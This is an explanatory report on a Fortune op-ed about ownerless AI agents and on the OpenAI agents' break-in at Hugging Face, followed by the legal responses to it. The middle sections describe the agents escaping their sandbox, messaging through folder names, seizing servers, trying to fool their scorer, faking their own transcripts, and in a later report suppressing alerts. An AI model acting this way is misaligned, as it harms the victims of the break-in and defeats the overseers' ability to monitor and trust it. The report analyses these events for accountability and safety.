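# The Fortune op-ed on AI agents with no owner and its proposal for an AI credit system

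## What does the op-ed argue, and who wrote it?

On 25 November 2026, the business magazine Fortune published an op-ed by P.A. Lopez, the founder of an advocacy group called the AI Rights Institute. Nine days earlier, California had sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, because OpenAI's agents had hacked into Hugging Face, a platform widely used to share AI models. Lopez (2026), in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, finds the suit somewhat reassuring because the agents belonged to OpenAI, so California knew whom to sue. Lopez worries about agents with no owner, because there would be no one to hold liable under the same law, and proposes an AI credit system in response. The phrase recalls the credit history that a bank checks before it lends. Lopez's other writing describes the system more fully, as a lasting record of an agent's conduct that others can check before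 they deal with it.

### Agents, weights, hosts and wallets

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser, a code runner or a payment account. OpenClaw, an open-source agent released in November 2025, can manage its user's inbox and calendar, run programs and browse the internet without waiting for a prompt, according to Krebs on Security's *How AI Assistants are Moving the Security Goalposts* (2026). In February 2026, OpenClaw began mass-deleting the email of Summer Yue, the director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to her own computer, where it was running. Lopez asks what happens when the person affected can't get to the computer an agent runs on and doesn't own it.

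An agent runs on a model, which is a very large collection of numbers called weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model many times over. This is presumably why counts of the attackers differ so much. The news agency AFP, in The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, wrote of two OpenAI models, while Lopez writes of about 700 agents.

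An agent also needs a host, a company that rents out the servers or model access it runs on. Lopez gives the example of DigitalOcean, where anyone can rent a server. The agent could pay its host from a wallet, a cryptocurrency account that any person or program holding its secret key can control. A blockchain checks only this key, whereas a bank normally asks who its customer is.

Liability is the legal duty to answer for harm, by paying compensation or penalties or by obeying a court order. It must fall on a person or a company. An agent is ownerless if nobody can find a person or company that controls it and answers for it. That definition covers two situations that Lopez tends not to distinguish. He first asks about an agent that "no longer belongs to anyone", and a few paragraphs later about agents whose origin "we can't even determine".

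A case from February 2026 shows why the difference matters. An agent named MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to matplotlib, a widely used plotting library. When a volunteer maintainer rejected it, the agent wrote and published an attack on his character. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), the maintainer's account on The Shamblog, describes the agent as "of unknown ownership", but a later instalment is titled "The Operator Came Forward". The agent had an operator all along, and better tracing would have identified that person sooner, but tracing can't help when an agent has no one behind it.

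### The argument, step by step

In order, the op-ed's reasoning goes like this:

1. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had an owner, OpenAI.
2. California could therefore sue that owner, and on 16 November it did.
3. New law and new infrastructure are strengthening this route. On 1 October two US senators, Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, presented a bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act, under which companies would be liable for hacking by their agents. On 10 November the Linux Foundation launched the Agent Name Service as a project. It is supposed to do for agents roughly what the Domain Name System, together with security certificates, does for websites, which is to let others verify who is behind them.
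4. Some agents will have no owner. Lopez imagines one, Lucy, that moves money into a wallet only it controls and copies itself to a rented server.
5. The two obvious responses, destroying such agents and waiting to find out whether they are sentient, both fail.
6. Hence the need for an AI credit system.

OpenAI has acknowledged that it owned the Hugging Face agents, according to The Indian Express' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*. A state has also filed suit, but the op-ed's headline goes further than these facts. The nine-day-old lawsuit shows that a state could find a defendant, but it doesn't establish liability. Civil claims would most likely be based on negligence, The Indian Express explains, so a plaintiff would have to show that the company failed to take precautions against a foreseeable harm. Lawyers who spoke to AFP in the summer regarded the whole question as untested. One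 of them, Ryan Calo of the University of Washington, expected later defendants to have a harder time than the first, because foreseeing such an incident "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen".

The bill and the name service exist, but any claim about what they will achieve is a forecast. Lopez acknowledges that even the Domain Name System does its job "imperfectly". A more basic limit is that a registry identifies only the agents that somebody has registered. A careless company might well register its agents, but a criminal who wants to stay hidden has every reason not to, and an agent with no owner has nobody to register it.

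The op-ed also forecasts that some agents will have no owner. Lopez thinks that agents with web access, an email account and a wallet "almost certainly exist already". He says that no agent has yet been documented cutting itself loose, but that no current technology would prevent it. Others with no stake in his proposal share the worry. The newsletter AI Frontiers notes that investigators did trace the Hugging Face agents to OpenAI, but warns that AIs without a human principal might try to run themselves on poorly monitored infrastructure, and that people harmed by untraceable agents have no recourse. It proposes an identification system that ties an agent's actions to registered records. Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, has a slightly different fear, because the agents he describes do have creators. He told CBS in August that he feared attacks by agents whose creators are not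 accountable for them.

The claim that destroying and waiting both fail is a judgement, and the most philosophical part of the piece. Against waiting, Lopez argues that nobody since Descartes has found a way to be certain of any experience but their own. He treats Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, as the spokesman for the other option. Suleyman argues that AI should remain a tool and never come to think of itself as anything more, and he names Lopez's institute at the top of his essay's bibliography as an example of the thinking he rejects. Lopez's argument works by elimination, but it leaves out at least one option, which is to make hosts legally responsible for what runs on their machines. Lopez has considered and rejected that option in other writing.

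The credit system is a proposal. Fortune's one-line summary of the piece is "The Hugging Face hack shows we need an AI credit system", but "shows" seems too strong. The agents in the hack had a known, rich and easily found owner. The hack can illustrate by contrast what would be missing in a case without such an owner, but we need other evidence to tell whether such cases will occur.

### Lopez and the AI Rights Institute

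Lopez came to AI from another field. His profile on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, introduces him as the creator of the "pataphor", a metaphor taken one stage further, which he introduced in 1991 and scholars in several disciplines have cited. In the op-ed he writes that he has spent almost ten years studying how AI systems behave when they pursue their own goals. That seems slightly exaggerated given his own account in the AI Rights Institute's *Google DeepMind Says ...We're Not Crazy?*, a post from late 2025. He dates his first project, an AI character named Sartoria, to 2018 and the institute to 2019, says the institute was "something of a pipe-dream" at the time, and describes returning to the subject in 2025 after three years on a graphic novel. He cheerfully recounts, at his own expense, that he then spent six months on a book for Oxford, which declined it because he lacked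 the credentials.

The AI Rights Institute's *What We Believe and What We Don't Believe* says that "Sentience is beside the point", because a chess computer can beat anyone without being sentient if it has better moves. The institute argues that most people follow rules for practical reasons, chiefly because a record of misconduct would follow them and get in the way of whatever they want to do next. An AI system that needs computing power the way people need food could have the same reason to follow rules if it had a reputation to lose. The institute would start with a system for tracking reputation, then shift legal liability to "qualifying" AI systems themselves. It argues that making hosts directly liable would only push the problem underground, since the agent would still have no reason of its own to behave.

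Lopez sets sentience aside in the op-ed but has written about it elsewhere. His paper *Beyond Control: AI Rights Recognition as a Safety Framework for Sentient Artificial Intelligence* sorts AI systems into emulation, cognition and sentience, according to PhilPeople. Two commenters under the institute's statement of beliefs, who sign as Sol and Caedris, object that sentience may be irrelevant to who pays for damage but still matters to whether a system can be harmed. That seems right, but it doesn't undermine the op-ed's argument so long as the argument is about liability, which it mostly is.

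The broader programme has some academic support. The institute cites the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, who argue on grounds of human safety that AIs should have basic private-law rights, such as making contracts and holding property, as corporations already do (Salib and Goldstein, 2026). The Future of Life Institute, which names Lopez's group among the long-standing advocates of such ideas, calls AI personhood "a profoundly bad idea". It points to a June 2026 poll in which 77% of registered voters said AI should always be a tool under human control, and only 11% thought advanced systems should eventually be eligible for rights or personhood. A credit record does not by itself give an agent any rights, so a reader can take the op-ed's proposal seriously and still think AI should always be a tool under human control.

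### The interest in RNWY

Lopez is also building RNWY, a reputation service for AI agents and anyone else with a cryptocurrency wallet. RNWY calculates a score from public blockchain data, such as how old a wallet is, whom it has dealt with and who vouches for it, and publishes both the score and the formula. A user can add a soulbound token, a blockchain record tied to one wallet that its holder cannot sell or transfer. RNWY's *The Nervous System* counts more than 150,000 agents across 11 blockchains. RNWY also has a marketplace where agents can take on paid jobs, with its own trust scores "gating every step".

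Lopez is clearly connected to RNWY. In his late 2025 post, he wrote that he had begun building this infrastructure, starting with an earlier identity service: "first AICitizen, and next RNWY". The institute's statement of beliefs mentions the reputation tracking "we're currently building at RNWY". RNWY's *One Day AI Will Be Colleagues* lists the institute under "Who We Are", and its *You Are Welcome Here* presents the service as what the institute's advocacy had been leading up to for nearly a decade.

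Fortune introduces Lopez only as the founder of the institute, which has worked since 2019 on legal and economic ways of holding AI to account, and repeats the sentence on its author page. The introductory note leaves out RNWY, through which he is building something very like the AI credit system he calls for, though Fortune does use these notes for disclosure. In July it ran a piece on the same hack, Toner (2026), *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time*, with a note disclosing that Helen Toner had once served, unpaid, on OpenAI's board.

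It is hard to say how much money is at stake, and it may be very little. An account with RNWY is free, RNWY covers the cost of the soulbound token, which is less than a cent, and a listing in the main public directory of agents costs the user about ten cents in network fees. One published snapshot of the marketplace showed a single open job. What the service could become matters more. RNWY sketches a future in which an agent with no history "pays more or gets locked out", which would give whoever keeps the histories a good deal of power. RNWY says its scoring method should become a public standard that anyone can implement, because control by a single company would amount to "rebuilding Equifax on the blockchain", a reference to the American credit bureau. This is only a stated intention, and RNWY marks the page it appears on as conceptual.

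RNWY's own material also gives reason to be cautious about the op-ed's forecast. Its timeline of AI describes assistants in the 2030s as "still property you own" and puts AI systems with their own wallets and pay in the 2040s or later. This need not contradict the op-ed, since a runaway agent could appear long before any economy is ready to employ one. Lopez also wrote in 2025 that developments he had expected in the 2040s were already arriving. But RNWY says that a wallet's reputation belongs to whoever controls the wallet, which at the moment is "almost always a person".

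## How was the Hugging Face attack traced to OpenAI?

California knew whom to sue because OpenAI had announced on 21 July 2026 that the agents were its own. Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in five days earlier but could not name the model behind it. During those five days, agents owned by a wealthy, well-known company looked to Hugging Face much like agents with no owner, so how the two companies worked out who was responsible bears directly on Lopez's argument.

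### The test and the message board

In early July OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which it also offers to the public, and the other was a research model it never intended to release. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must exploit a known flaw in a program and bring back a secret string, the "flag", as proof. To measure the most the models could do, OpenAI turned off some of the safeguards that normally stop them from hacking. It ran each agent in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment without direct internet access. The agents could still install software through Artifactory, a package store inside OpenAI's network.

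Many of the tasks were impossible, though OpenAI had not meant them to be. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that 30–40% of its target programs cannot be beaten through the intended flaw. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They examined the incident at OpenAI's request and concluded that an impossible task pushed an agent to search widely for a way to cheat.

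OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents at once and meant to keep them isolated from one another. On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task noticed that it could create folders in Artifactory and that other agents were using the same store. It put a request for help in a folder's name. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were writing to each other this way, and by 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among the hardest 22%.

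The agents quickly began using the board to organise work. One agent with a large budget handed out hundreds of assignments, and others recruited agents that were about to run out of budget for experiments likely to ruin the recruits' chances of passing. Some agents impersonated others, so the agents eventually devised a way to sign messages cryptographically.

### The break-in

On 9 July the agents took over a sandbox that a customer was renting from Modal, a cloud computing company. Modal's technology chief said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the customer had left it open, so anyone on the internet could run code there. The agents used it to reach the internet more freely and later as a base for the attack. On 10 July one of them found working Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed online and posted them to the board.

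Early the next morning, the same agent made a Hugging Face server expose private files. By the afternoon, another agent could run its own commands on Hugging Face's machines. Hundreds of agents stopped what they were doing and joined the attack, bringing the total to about 700. Roughly 95% of them ran on the research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, so AFP's count of two models and Lopez's count of 700 agents are both correct. In under 13 hours, they went from running code on a single machine to having administrator access across several of Hugging Face's computing clusters. They copied private data and source code. Most of the agents stopped running early on 12 July, probably because something at OpenAI shut them down unexpectedly, and Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

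Accounts of how long the incident lasted range from two and a half days to six, mostly because they start counting from different events. Hugging Face counted "roughly two and a half days" inside its own infrastructure, in a passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *Hugging Face Publishes a Technical Writeup of the OpenAI Autonomous Exploit*. That fits the roughly 58 hours between the first leak of files on 11 July and the last action the company recovered, on the afternoon of 13 July. Its full reconstruction covers about four and a half days because it begins on 9 July in the sandbox at Modal, as the replay in Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion* shows. The six days in Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) are probably the period that OpenAI set for the outside investigators, 7 to 13 July. The agents had not yet entered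 Hugging Face's systems during the first half of that period.

### What the agents wanted

The first explanation, given in OpenAI's statement of 21 July, was that the models had broken in to obtain test solutions from Hugging Face's database (OpenAI, 2026). Hugging Face agreed in the technical timeline it published later that month. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's view that the agent meant to "steal the test solutions rather than solve the challenge on its own".

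Wijk and colleagues think this is mostly wrong, because the agents already had the answers by then. Within hours of the board's first message, the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags and could produce the right one for any task. But they worried about the scorer, because they had concluded from the ExploitGym paper that it would read the record of their actions and fail any agent that had obtained a flag by the wrong route. They attacked Hugging Face mainly hoping to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI was not using a scorer that read these records, so the agents could have submitted their flags on the first night and got full marks.

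METR and Redwood's version is better supported. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, whereas Hugging Face had to infer a motive from what the agents did on its machines. The difference is smaller than it sounds, since in both versions the agents were cheating on a test, but it matters for attribution. Hugging Face could see what the agents took, but the evidence of why they took it was at OpenAI. Hugging Face gave no motive in its 16 July disclosure, and the theory that the agents were stealing answers appeared only after OpenAI came forward and explained that there was a test.

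### Who knew what, and when

Hugging Face noticed the attack first, when its monitoring system, which uses AI to pick out real threats from routine noise, flagged the intrusion. The company tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because these contained real attack code. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which it ran on its own machines.

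Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, drew on more than 17,000 recorded events, a count that later rose to about 17,600. The company could tell from these events that an autonomous agent had run the whole campaign. It also thought the agent used software made for security research, which was a good guess. But it described the model as "still not known" because it could not tell whether the attacker had used a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight model with none. Hugging Face had reported the case to law enforcement, and according to Satter, Seetharaman and Cai, in *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, it called the FBI before OpenAI got in touch about its own role.

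On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data, according to the technical report OpenAI published in August. On 19 July, a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents in an ExploitGym run that were attacking OpenAI's own network, but staff saw no connection with Hugging Face.

The connection emerged on 20 July, during the clean-up. OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account at an outside service, and contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials after the break-in, and that its own investigation had found the same storage account and the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, a reconstruction based on a talk OpenAI gave in August, Willison (2026) also writes that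 OpenAI realised its role when it learned that the credentials no longer worked.

OpenAI's July statement said its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally", which made the discovery sound more like a success of its own monitoring than it was. The statement is true of the alert on 19 July, but that alert was about something else, and the attack on Hugging Face had ended six days earlier. OpenAI might have taken considerably longer to find out about the attack if the agents had left its own network alone.

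OpenAI had also missed earlier chances to respond. On 27 June, its security staff traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using Artifactory as a message board, and advised that the run could continue. On 5 July, after the agents' traffic had crashed Artifactory, staff found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline and fixed the weaknesses they knew of, and the tests resumed on 7 July. The new message board appeared the next day. OpenAI acknowledges that it could have responded sooner based on some of the early signals.

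### Could Hugging Face have found the owner alone?

Hugging Face's most useful clue was the address of OpenAI's server, although it is unclear from OpenAI's report when Hugging Face first noticed it. On 10 July, before the break-in, Hugging Face had also rejected some of the agents as bots because their requests came from an OpenAI server. The agents had also stored their tools and stolen data in two public repositories, from which a security firm writing in SC Media's *Dead drops in public* retrieved 510 files.

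Without OpenAI's logs, however, Hugging Face could only have guessed at the culprit from this evidence. The agents had worked through a stranger's sandbox and used other people's credentials, so many of the trails led first to another victim. OpenAI's address was a better lead, but an outside attacker who had broken into OpenAI first could also have used it. That theory would have been reasonable, because someone was attacking OpenAI's network at the time.

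With the FBI's help, Hugging Face would probably have got as far as asking OpenAI, but proving the link would still have depended on OpenAI's records and its willingness to search them honestly.

Outsiders have since had more success. In September an independent researcher in Germany, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, found that OpenAI's agents had hijacked two Hugging Face accounts and probed the site as early as 13 May, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weakness 2 months before hack* (2026). OpenAI's employees reportedly realised that their AI had attacked RubyGems, a software package repository, only after the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, had discovered this. So a victim does not always need the owner to come forward. But these researchers already knew how OpenAI's agents behaved. A threat researcher at the security company SentinelOne said the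 May activity matched the agents' known behaviour "to a tee", a comparison nobody could have made on 16 July.

### How far to trust the record

Much of what is known about the agents comes from transcripts that some of the agents had tampered with. Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, at least 96 in all. To fool the scorer, the agents had found a way to make the record show one command while the computer ran another. In the cases the investigators read, the agents showed no sign of trying to fool people. All the falsified entries the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but they could not rule out a more skilful forgery that they had missed. The tampering makes it harder to establish exactly what each agent did, but it casts little doubt on whose agents they were, because the credentials and the server address were independent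 evidence.

The investigation had other limits. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the dates they could cover and could redact anything not already public. They say they flag every redaction important to their conclusions, such as some details of how OpenAI trained the research model. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of GPT-5.6 Sol, which they relied on heavily to read the transcripts. It was one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

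They did not examine OpenAI's own investigation, which is the most important limit for attribution. The account of how OpenAI discovered its role therefore comes largely from OpenAI. A Reuters report by Satter and colleagues, based partly on an interview with Hugging Face's co-founder Thomas Wolf, supports the outline of that account. It dates the companies' first contact about the hack to around 20 July, presumably because Wolf did not count a customer's enquiry three days earlier. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the Reuters story contained "several inaccuracies" but did not identify them.

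### An owner that others can identify

Investigators traced the agents to OpenAI, as AI Frontiers says, but the investigators who made the link were largely OpenAI's own, working with evidence from Hugging Face. OpenAI then published the result. Lopez reasons that California knew whom to sue because the agents belonged to OpenAI, but ownership alone was not enough to identify them. For days, neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI knew whose they were. A smaller company with less to lose from a later exposure might have switched its agents off without telling anyone, and a criminal would have.

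The attack was also comparatively easy to trace. The agents kept running on OpenAI's computers and did not copy their weights elsewhere, so OpenAI always had logs that someone could check. A registry such as the Agent Name Service would probably not have helped much, because OpenAI never meant these agents to reach the internet and had no reason to register them. Once they got out, they used other people's accounts.

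The legal gap Lopez describes is therefore wider than he suggests, because it also includes agents that have an owner nobody can find. Someone can still be held liable for those agents, so requiring companies to keep reliable logs and report what their agents have done could close much of the gap.

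## Does the California lawsuit show that corporate liability can work?

OpenAI is probably about as easy to sue as any owner of an AI agent will be. It has admitted that the agents were its own, it has the money to pay, and its headquarters are in San Francisco, where California filed suit on 16 November 2026. So far, California has shown only that there is someone to sue. Whether OpenAI will lose, pay or change its behavior depends on what the state can prove and what a court could then order. A private victim would probably have a harder time than the state.

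### What California alleges

Rob Bonta, the state's attorney general, sued OpenAI Group PBC, which runs the business, and the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls it. He also listed 100 "Does", defendants he may name later, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

Bonta makes two claims. The first is that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. He alleges that the company let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. He also alleges that it misled the public by promising strict controls and constant oversight while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). The second claim is that OpenAI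 created a public nuisance, which in California means something that affects a community or a considerable number of people. International Business Times UK reports the state's argument that society gains too little from unsafe testing to justify the danger to everyone whose systems the agents might enter.

The claim about misleading the public looks the stronger of the two. OpenAI's promises are on record, and much of what its staff overlooked has been on record since August. The nuisance claim is harder to support because the agents' known victims are particular organisations rather than the public at large. Bonta also cites possible attacks on power grids, hospitals and banks, but these have not happened.

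According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that this is more than the company had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", which makes the incidents sound more alike than they may be. OpenAI reported losing control in each case, but nobody has confirmed that all of them were cyberattacks. OpenAI says it has found no other incident as severe. California cites as a counterexample an agent that hacked into an Australian government health statistics portal in June.

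OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri responded that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He has a point, since Anthropic and Meta have both said that their AI systems hacked into places they shouldn't have. But this is a weak legal defence, which at most might help OpenAI argue that its precautions were normal for the industry. OpenAI also denies Bonta's charge that it stonewalled his investigation, and says it briefed his office several times. Bonta says the company answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

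No court had ruled on any of this when news of the suit appeared. A defendant in California normally has 30 days after receiving a complaint to respond, so early December is too soon to judge the case by its results.

### What would OpenAI have to pay?

California is asking for a civil penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The total depends on what the court counts as one violation. It could count, for example, the 80 losses of control, the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face, or the 17,600 events in Hugging Face's records. For comparison, *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...* (Fortune, 2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI was taking in about $50 billion a year, or roughly $95,000 a minute.

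| One violation is | Number | Penalty per defendant | Penalty for both named defendants | Time OpenAI takes to earn that in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One loss of control | 80 | $200,000 | $400,000 | 4 minutes |
| One agent in the attack | 700 | $1.75 million | $3.5 million | 37 minutes |
| One recorded event | 17,600 | $44 million | $88 million | 15 hours |

These figures assume that California proves every violation and that the court awards the full $2,500 for each. The state's best chance of a larger sum is probably to count misleading statements instead of hacks. In a case about pelvic mesh implants, California's courts counted each of Johnson & Johnson's misleading communications and ordered the company to pay about $302 million, which is a little over two days of revenue for OpenAI.

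So the penalties alone would hardly deter a company of this size, and they would go to the government. NPR reports that California also wants "monetary damages", which suggests compensation. Other accounts describe the demands differently. International Business Times UK lists penalties, the return of any money or property OpenAI acquired through unfair competition, and disgorgement (giving up profits made through misconduct).

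Disgorgement could in theory cost OpenAI far more than the penalties, but someone would have to work out how much the company earned from the misconduct. OpenAI never meant to release the research model that ran most of the agents, and the hacking test brought in no revenue. California would do better to argue that OpenAI's safety promises helped it sell ChatGPT. Even then, the state would have to separate the customers who cared about those promises from everyone else, and OpenAI has been losing money overall.

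The injunction matters more. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that California wants the court to make OpenAI install monitoring systems and build secure testing environments. For a company that launches tens of thousands of agents at once, slower and more closely monitored tests could easily cost more than any figure in the table. It won't be easy for the judge to define adequate monitoring in terms that still make sense a year later. OpenAI might also say that it has already made the necessary changes. But Bonta points out in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) that OpenAI reported in October, months after the attack, that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

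Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, sees another benefit in discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over evidence. He told Myrow (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, that it could produce a fuller account of what happened. That would be valuable because the account of how OpenAI learned of its own role still comes largely from OpenAI. A settlement before trial could cut discovery short, though it might still change how OpenAI runs its tests.

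OpenAI had begun to change before California sued. It promised stronger safeguards after the attack, and by the end of September it had announced a pause in training its latest models. It is hard to tell how much of this came from fear of liability. Attorneys general from several states had written to the company by 4 August, but it also faced bad publicity and worried customers.

### Could a victim win?

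Hugging Face has indicated it won't sue, and in September Nvidia announced an agreement to buy it. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, filed the first suit over the attack. LASST says it has not, to its knowledge, suffered such a hack itself. Its founder, Tyler Whitmer, told Politico's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026) that it was important that "somebody do it". OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

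If Hugging Face changed its mind or another victim came forward, the most obvious claim would be negligence. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the state's Civil Code describes negligence as a lack of "ordinary care or skill". The victim would have to prove that the defendant was careless and that this caused the loss.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, thought this might be quite difficult. In *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?*, he suggests that Hugging Face's strongest argument would be that OpenAI was unreasonable to relax the models' safeguards. But there are good reasons to test what a model can do without them. Nobody has settled what reasonable care means in testing such a model, and the developer has most of the evidence.

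The case for negligence has become much stronger since Weil wrote this, within days of OpenAI's announcement in July. On 4 August the Iowa Attorney General (2026), in a joint letter with other states, faulted OpenAI for not confirming that its test environment was actually isolated. In a report later that month, OpenAI disclosed the two warnings before the attack, including the discovery of an earlier message board on 27 June. NPR reports that the company has also admitted not monitoring its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. A victim could therefore accept that hacking tests are worthwhile and argue only that OpenAI should have investigated more thoroughly before restarting them.

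A victim would have an easier case if the law treated AI agents like employees. Had an OpenAI employee broken into Hugging Face to cheat on an internal exercise, the company would have had to pay, however carefully it had hired and trained that person. This is vicarious liability, in which one party is liable for another's wrong. But it requires a wrongdoer who has legal duties, and AI agents currently have none. The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* describes two ways around this. The law could impose duties on agents without giving them rights, or it could treat an agent's act as illegal whenever the same act by a human would be.

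Even with such a change, an owner wouldn't be liable for everything its agent did. Weil compares the agent to a nightclub bouncer. The club is liable if the bouncer breaks a customer's arm by being too rough at the door, but not if he leaves his post to attack a romantic rival. The Hugging Face agents were like the rough bouncer, because they were trying to get a top score on the test OpenAI had set them. Lucy, the imaginary runaway in Lopez's op-ed, is closer to the bouncer who leaves his post, at least if it copies itself to a rented server for its own purposes. An employer-style rule might therefore not make Lucy's former owner liable, even if everyone knew who that was.

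The law firm Dickinson Wright is more confident that companies will have to answer for their agents. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) explains that the law treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it, so a company cannot defend itself by saying that its agent acted on its own. The firm cites a 2024 case in which a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada to what its website chatbot had told a customer. But the tribunal did so because it found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Treating an agent as a tool stops its user from blaming it, but a victim usually still has to show that the user intended the harm or was careless.

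The hacking laws are hard to apply here because they require intent. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a victim sue over losses of at least $5,000, but it applies only to people who "intentionally" access a computer without authorisation. OpenAI intended to run the agents, but nothing published so far suggests that anyone there intended them to enter Hugging Face. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing in September that existing law struggles with hacking that no human intended (葉, 2026, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*).

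LASST faces much the same problem under California's hacking law, because it has to show that OpenAI acted "knowingly". It is also suing under the Unfair Competition Law, which since 2004 has let private parties sue only if they have lost money or property. LASST may argue that it lost staff time because of the attack. The attorney general doesn't have to show such a loss, which is one reason we can learn little from California's suit about a private victim's chances.

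### What AB 316 changes

LASST expects OpenAI to argue that the agents, not the company, did the hacking. To block this argument, it relies on AB 316, a California law in force since 1 January 2026. The law, codified as *Civil Code section 1714.46*, bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI from arguing in its defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The law firm Baker Botts calls this prohibition narrow but targeted.

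The law is narrow. A defendant can still offer evidence about causation and about whether anyone could have foreseen the harm, and can argue that other people share the blame, according to a summary by AGORA, a database of AI laws. A company can therefore still make much of the forbidden argument in another form. OpenAI cannot tell a jury that it is innocent because the agents acted on their own, but it can say that no sensible company would have expected hundreds of agents to organise an attack by naming folders. The jury would then have to weigh that claim against the June warning.

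AB 316 also creates no new grounds for a lawsuit. It removes one defense, but the plaintiff still has to prove the claim. If LASST cannot show that OpenAI knowingly caused the break-in, barring OpenAI from blaming the agents won't help LASST.

The section's wording may cause LASST another problem, because it covers AI that a plaintiff says has caused harm "to the plaintiff", and LASST doesn't claim that the agents hacked it. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes LASST's argument that OpenAI is responsible as both the developer and the deployer of the AI. That argument describes OpenAI's role well but doesn't identify any harm to LASST. Hugging Face would easily meet this requirement.

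### Weil's case for strict liability

Weil thinks that developing the most capable AI models should carry strict liability, which means victims would not have to prove carelessness. The law already applies this rule to a few activities that remain dangerous even when people take reasonable care, such as blasting with explosives, crop dusting and keeping wild animals. Someone whose tiger escapes and mauls a neighbour has to pay for the injuries even if the cage was well built.

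Weil also addresses harm too great for any developer to pay for. Even a very rich company could be judgment-proof, meaning it has too few assets to cover what a court could award, if its agents shut down critical infrastructure. He would therefore require developers to carry liability insurance. They would need it from the first internal use of a model, or even earlier, because the Hugging Face attack came from an internal test and most AI rules apply only after release.

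Some risks are too large for insurers to cover. Weil wants courts to address these by awarding punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's actual loss, when the damage was modest but could have been enormous. The developer would then have to pay for taking the risk while it could still afford to. Bills in Rhode Island and New York, which adopt part of his approach, would make the developer liable for an AI's wrongful act if neither a user nor anyone who had adapted the model intended the act or was careless about it.

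The Hugging Face attack is a weaker example for Weil than it seemed in July. He offered it as a case in which a developer's reasonable precautions failed. Bonta calls it "the predictable result" of a culture that put growth ahead of safety. If Bonta is right, ordinary negligence law could deal with the case, and we learn little from the attack about what happens when a developer is careful. But Weil's proposal doesn't depend on this example. He points out that developers cannot yet verify whether a model will reliably pursue the goals they intended. A more careful company than OpenAI could therefore take every known precaution and still lose control of its agents.

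Strict liability might also discourage testing, though this objection doesn't seem decisive. Everyone benefits when a developer finds out that its model can hack, but the developer would pay for any accident during the test. A developer that skipped the test would still be liable for whatever the untested model did after release, so it would have a good reason to run the test somewhere more secure instead.

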